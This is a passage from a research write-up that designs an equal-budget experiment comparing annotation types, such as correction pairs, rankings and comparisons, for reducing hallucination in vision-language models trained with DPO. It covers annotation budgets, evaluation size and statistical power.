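Wu and colleagues came close to a test with equal budgets. They collected detailed feedback and comparisons from the same workers, with the same time and pay per question. The model trained on detailed feedback did better on all three types of error (irrelevance, factual errors and missing information) in both automatic and human evaluation. However, it was a small text-only model, and it learned from a separate reward model for each type. The experiment is good evidence for detailed feedback in general, but it does not show whether correction pairs would reduce hallucination in image descriptions.

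A direct test would use one recent vision-language model to write all the responses, so that no group starts with off-policy text. The researchers would randomly assign prompts to different kinds of annotation and give each group the same number of paid hours. The onPanda study's mean times indicate how many annotations each group could complete in, for example, 100 hours.

| Annotation | Amount in 100 hours |
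|---|---|
| Separate comparisons, if each takes half as long as a ranking of four | 1,050 pairs |
| Rankings of four responses | 526 rankings, or about 3,160 overlapping pairs |
| Edited responses | 506 responses, or about 480 correction pairs |
| Correcting a token and letting the model continue | 698 prompts, or about 5,190 overlapping pairs |

The main test should use plain DPO for every group, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each. A second version could first fine-tune each model on its preferred responses, since this step made a large difference in OPA-DPO. Without it, corrections might do worse only because people wrote some of the words in them. Applying this step only to the correction group would unfairly favor corrections.

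One further group would show whether the location of errors matters. The researchers could take the corrected responses, count the errors in each and use the counts to choose between two responses to the same prompt. A model trained on those choices would benefit from the annotators' careful checking but wouldn't learn where the errors were. If it did as well as the model trained on the correction pairs, the main value of correction would be more accurate labels. (This requires correcting two responses per prompt, so it should be a separate comparison with its own budget.)

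The evaluation needs to be much larger than MHumanEval. At an error rate of about 20%, the difference between two models has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points on MHumanEval's 146 responses and 1.8 points on 1,000 responses. Only the larger test could reliably detect a difference of 5 points. People should check at least a sample for errors in number, position and action, and the researchers should report coverage for every model. Each group also needs several training runs, because differences between runs can be as large as many of the effects reported so far.

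Finally, the experiment should cover several budgets, such as 25, 100 and 400 hours, because the better method may depend on the budget. Corrections might do better on small budgets but not on larger ones, where there are enough comparisons for the noise to average out. In Kreutzer and colleagues' results, for example, marks became the better choice only after several hours of annotation.
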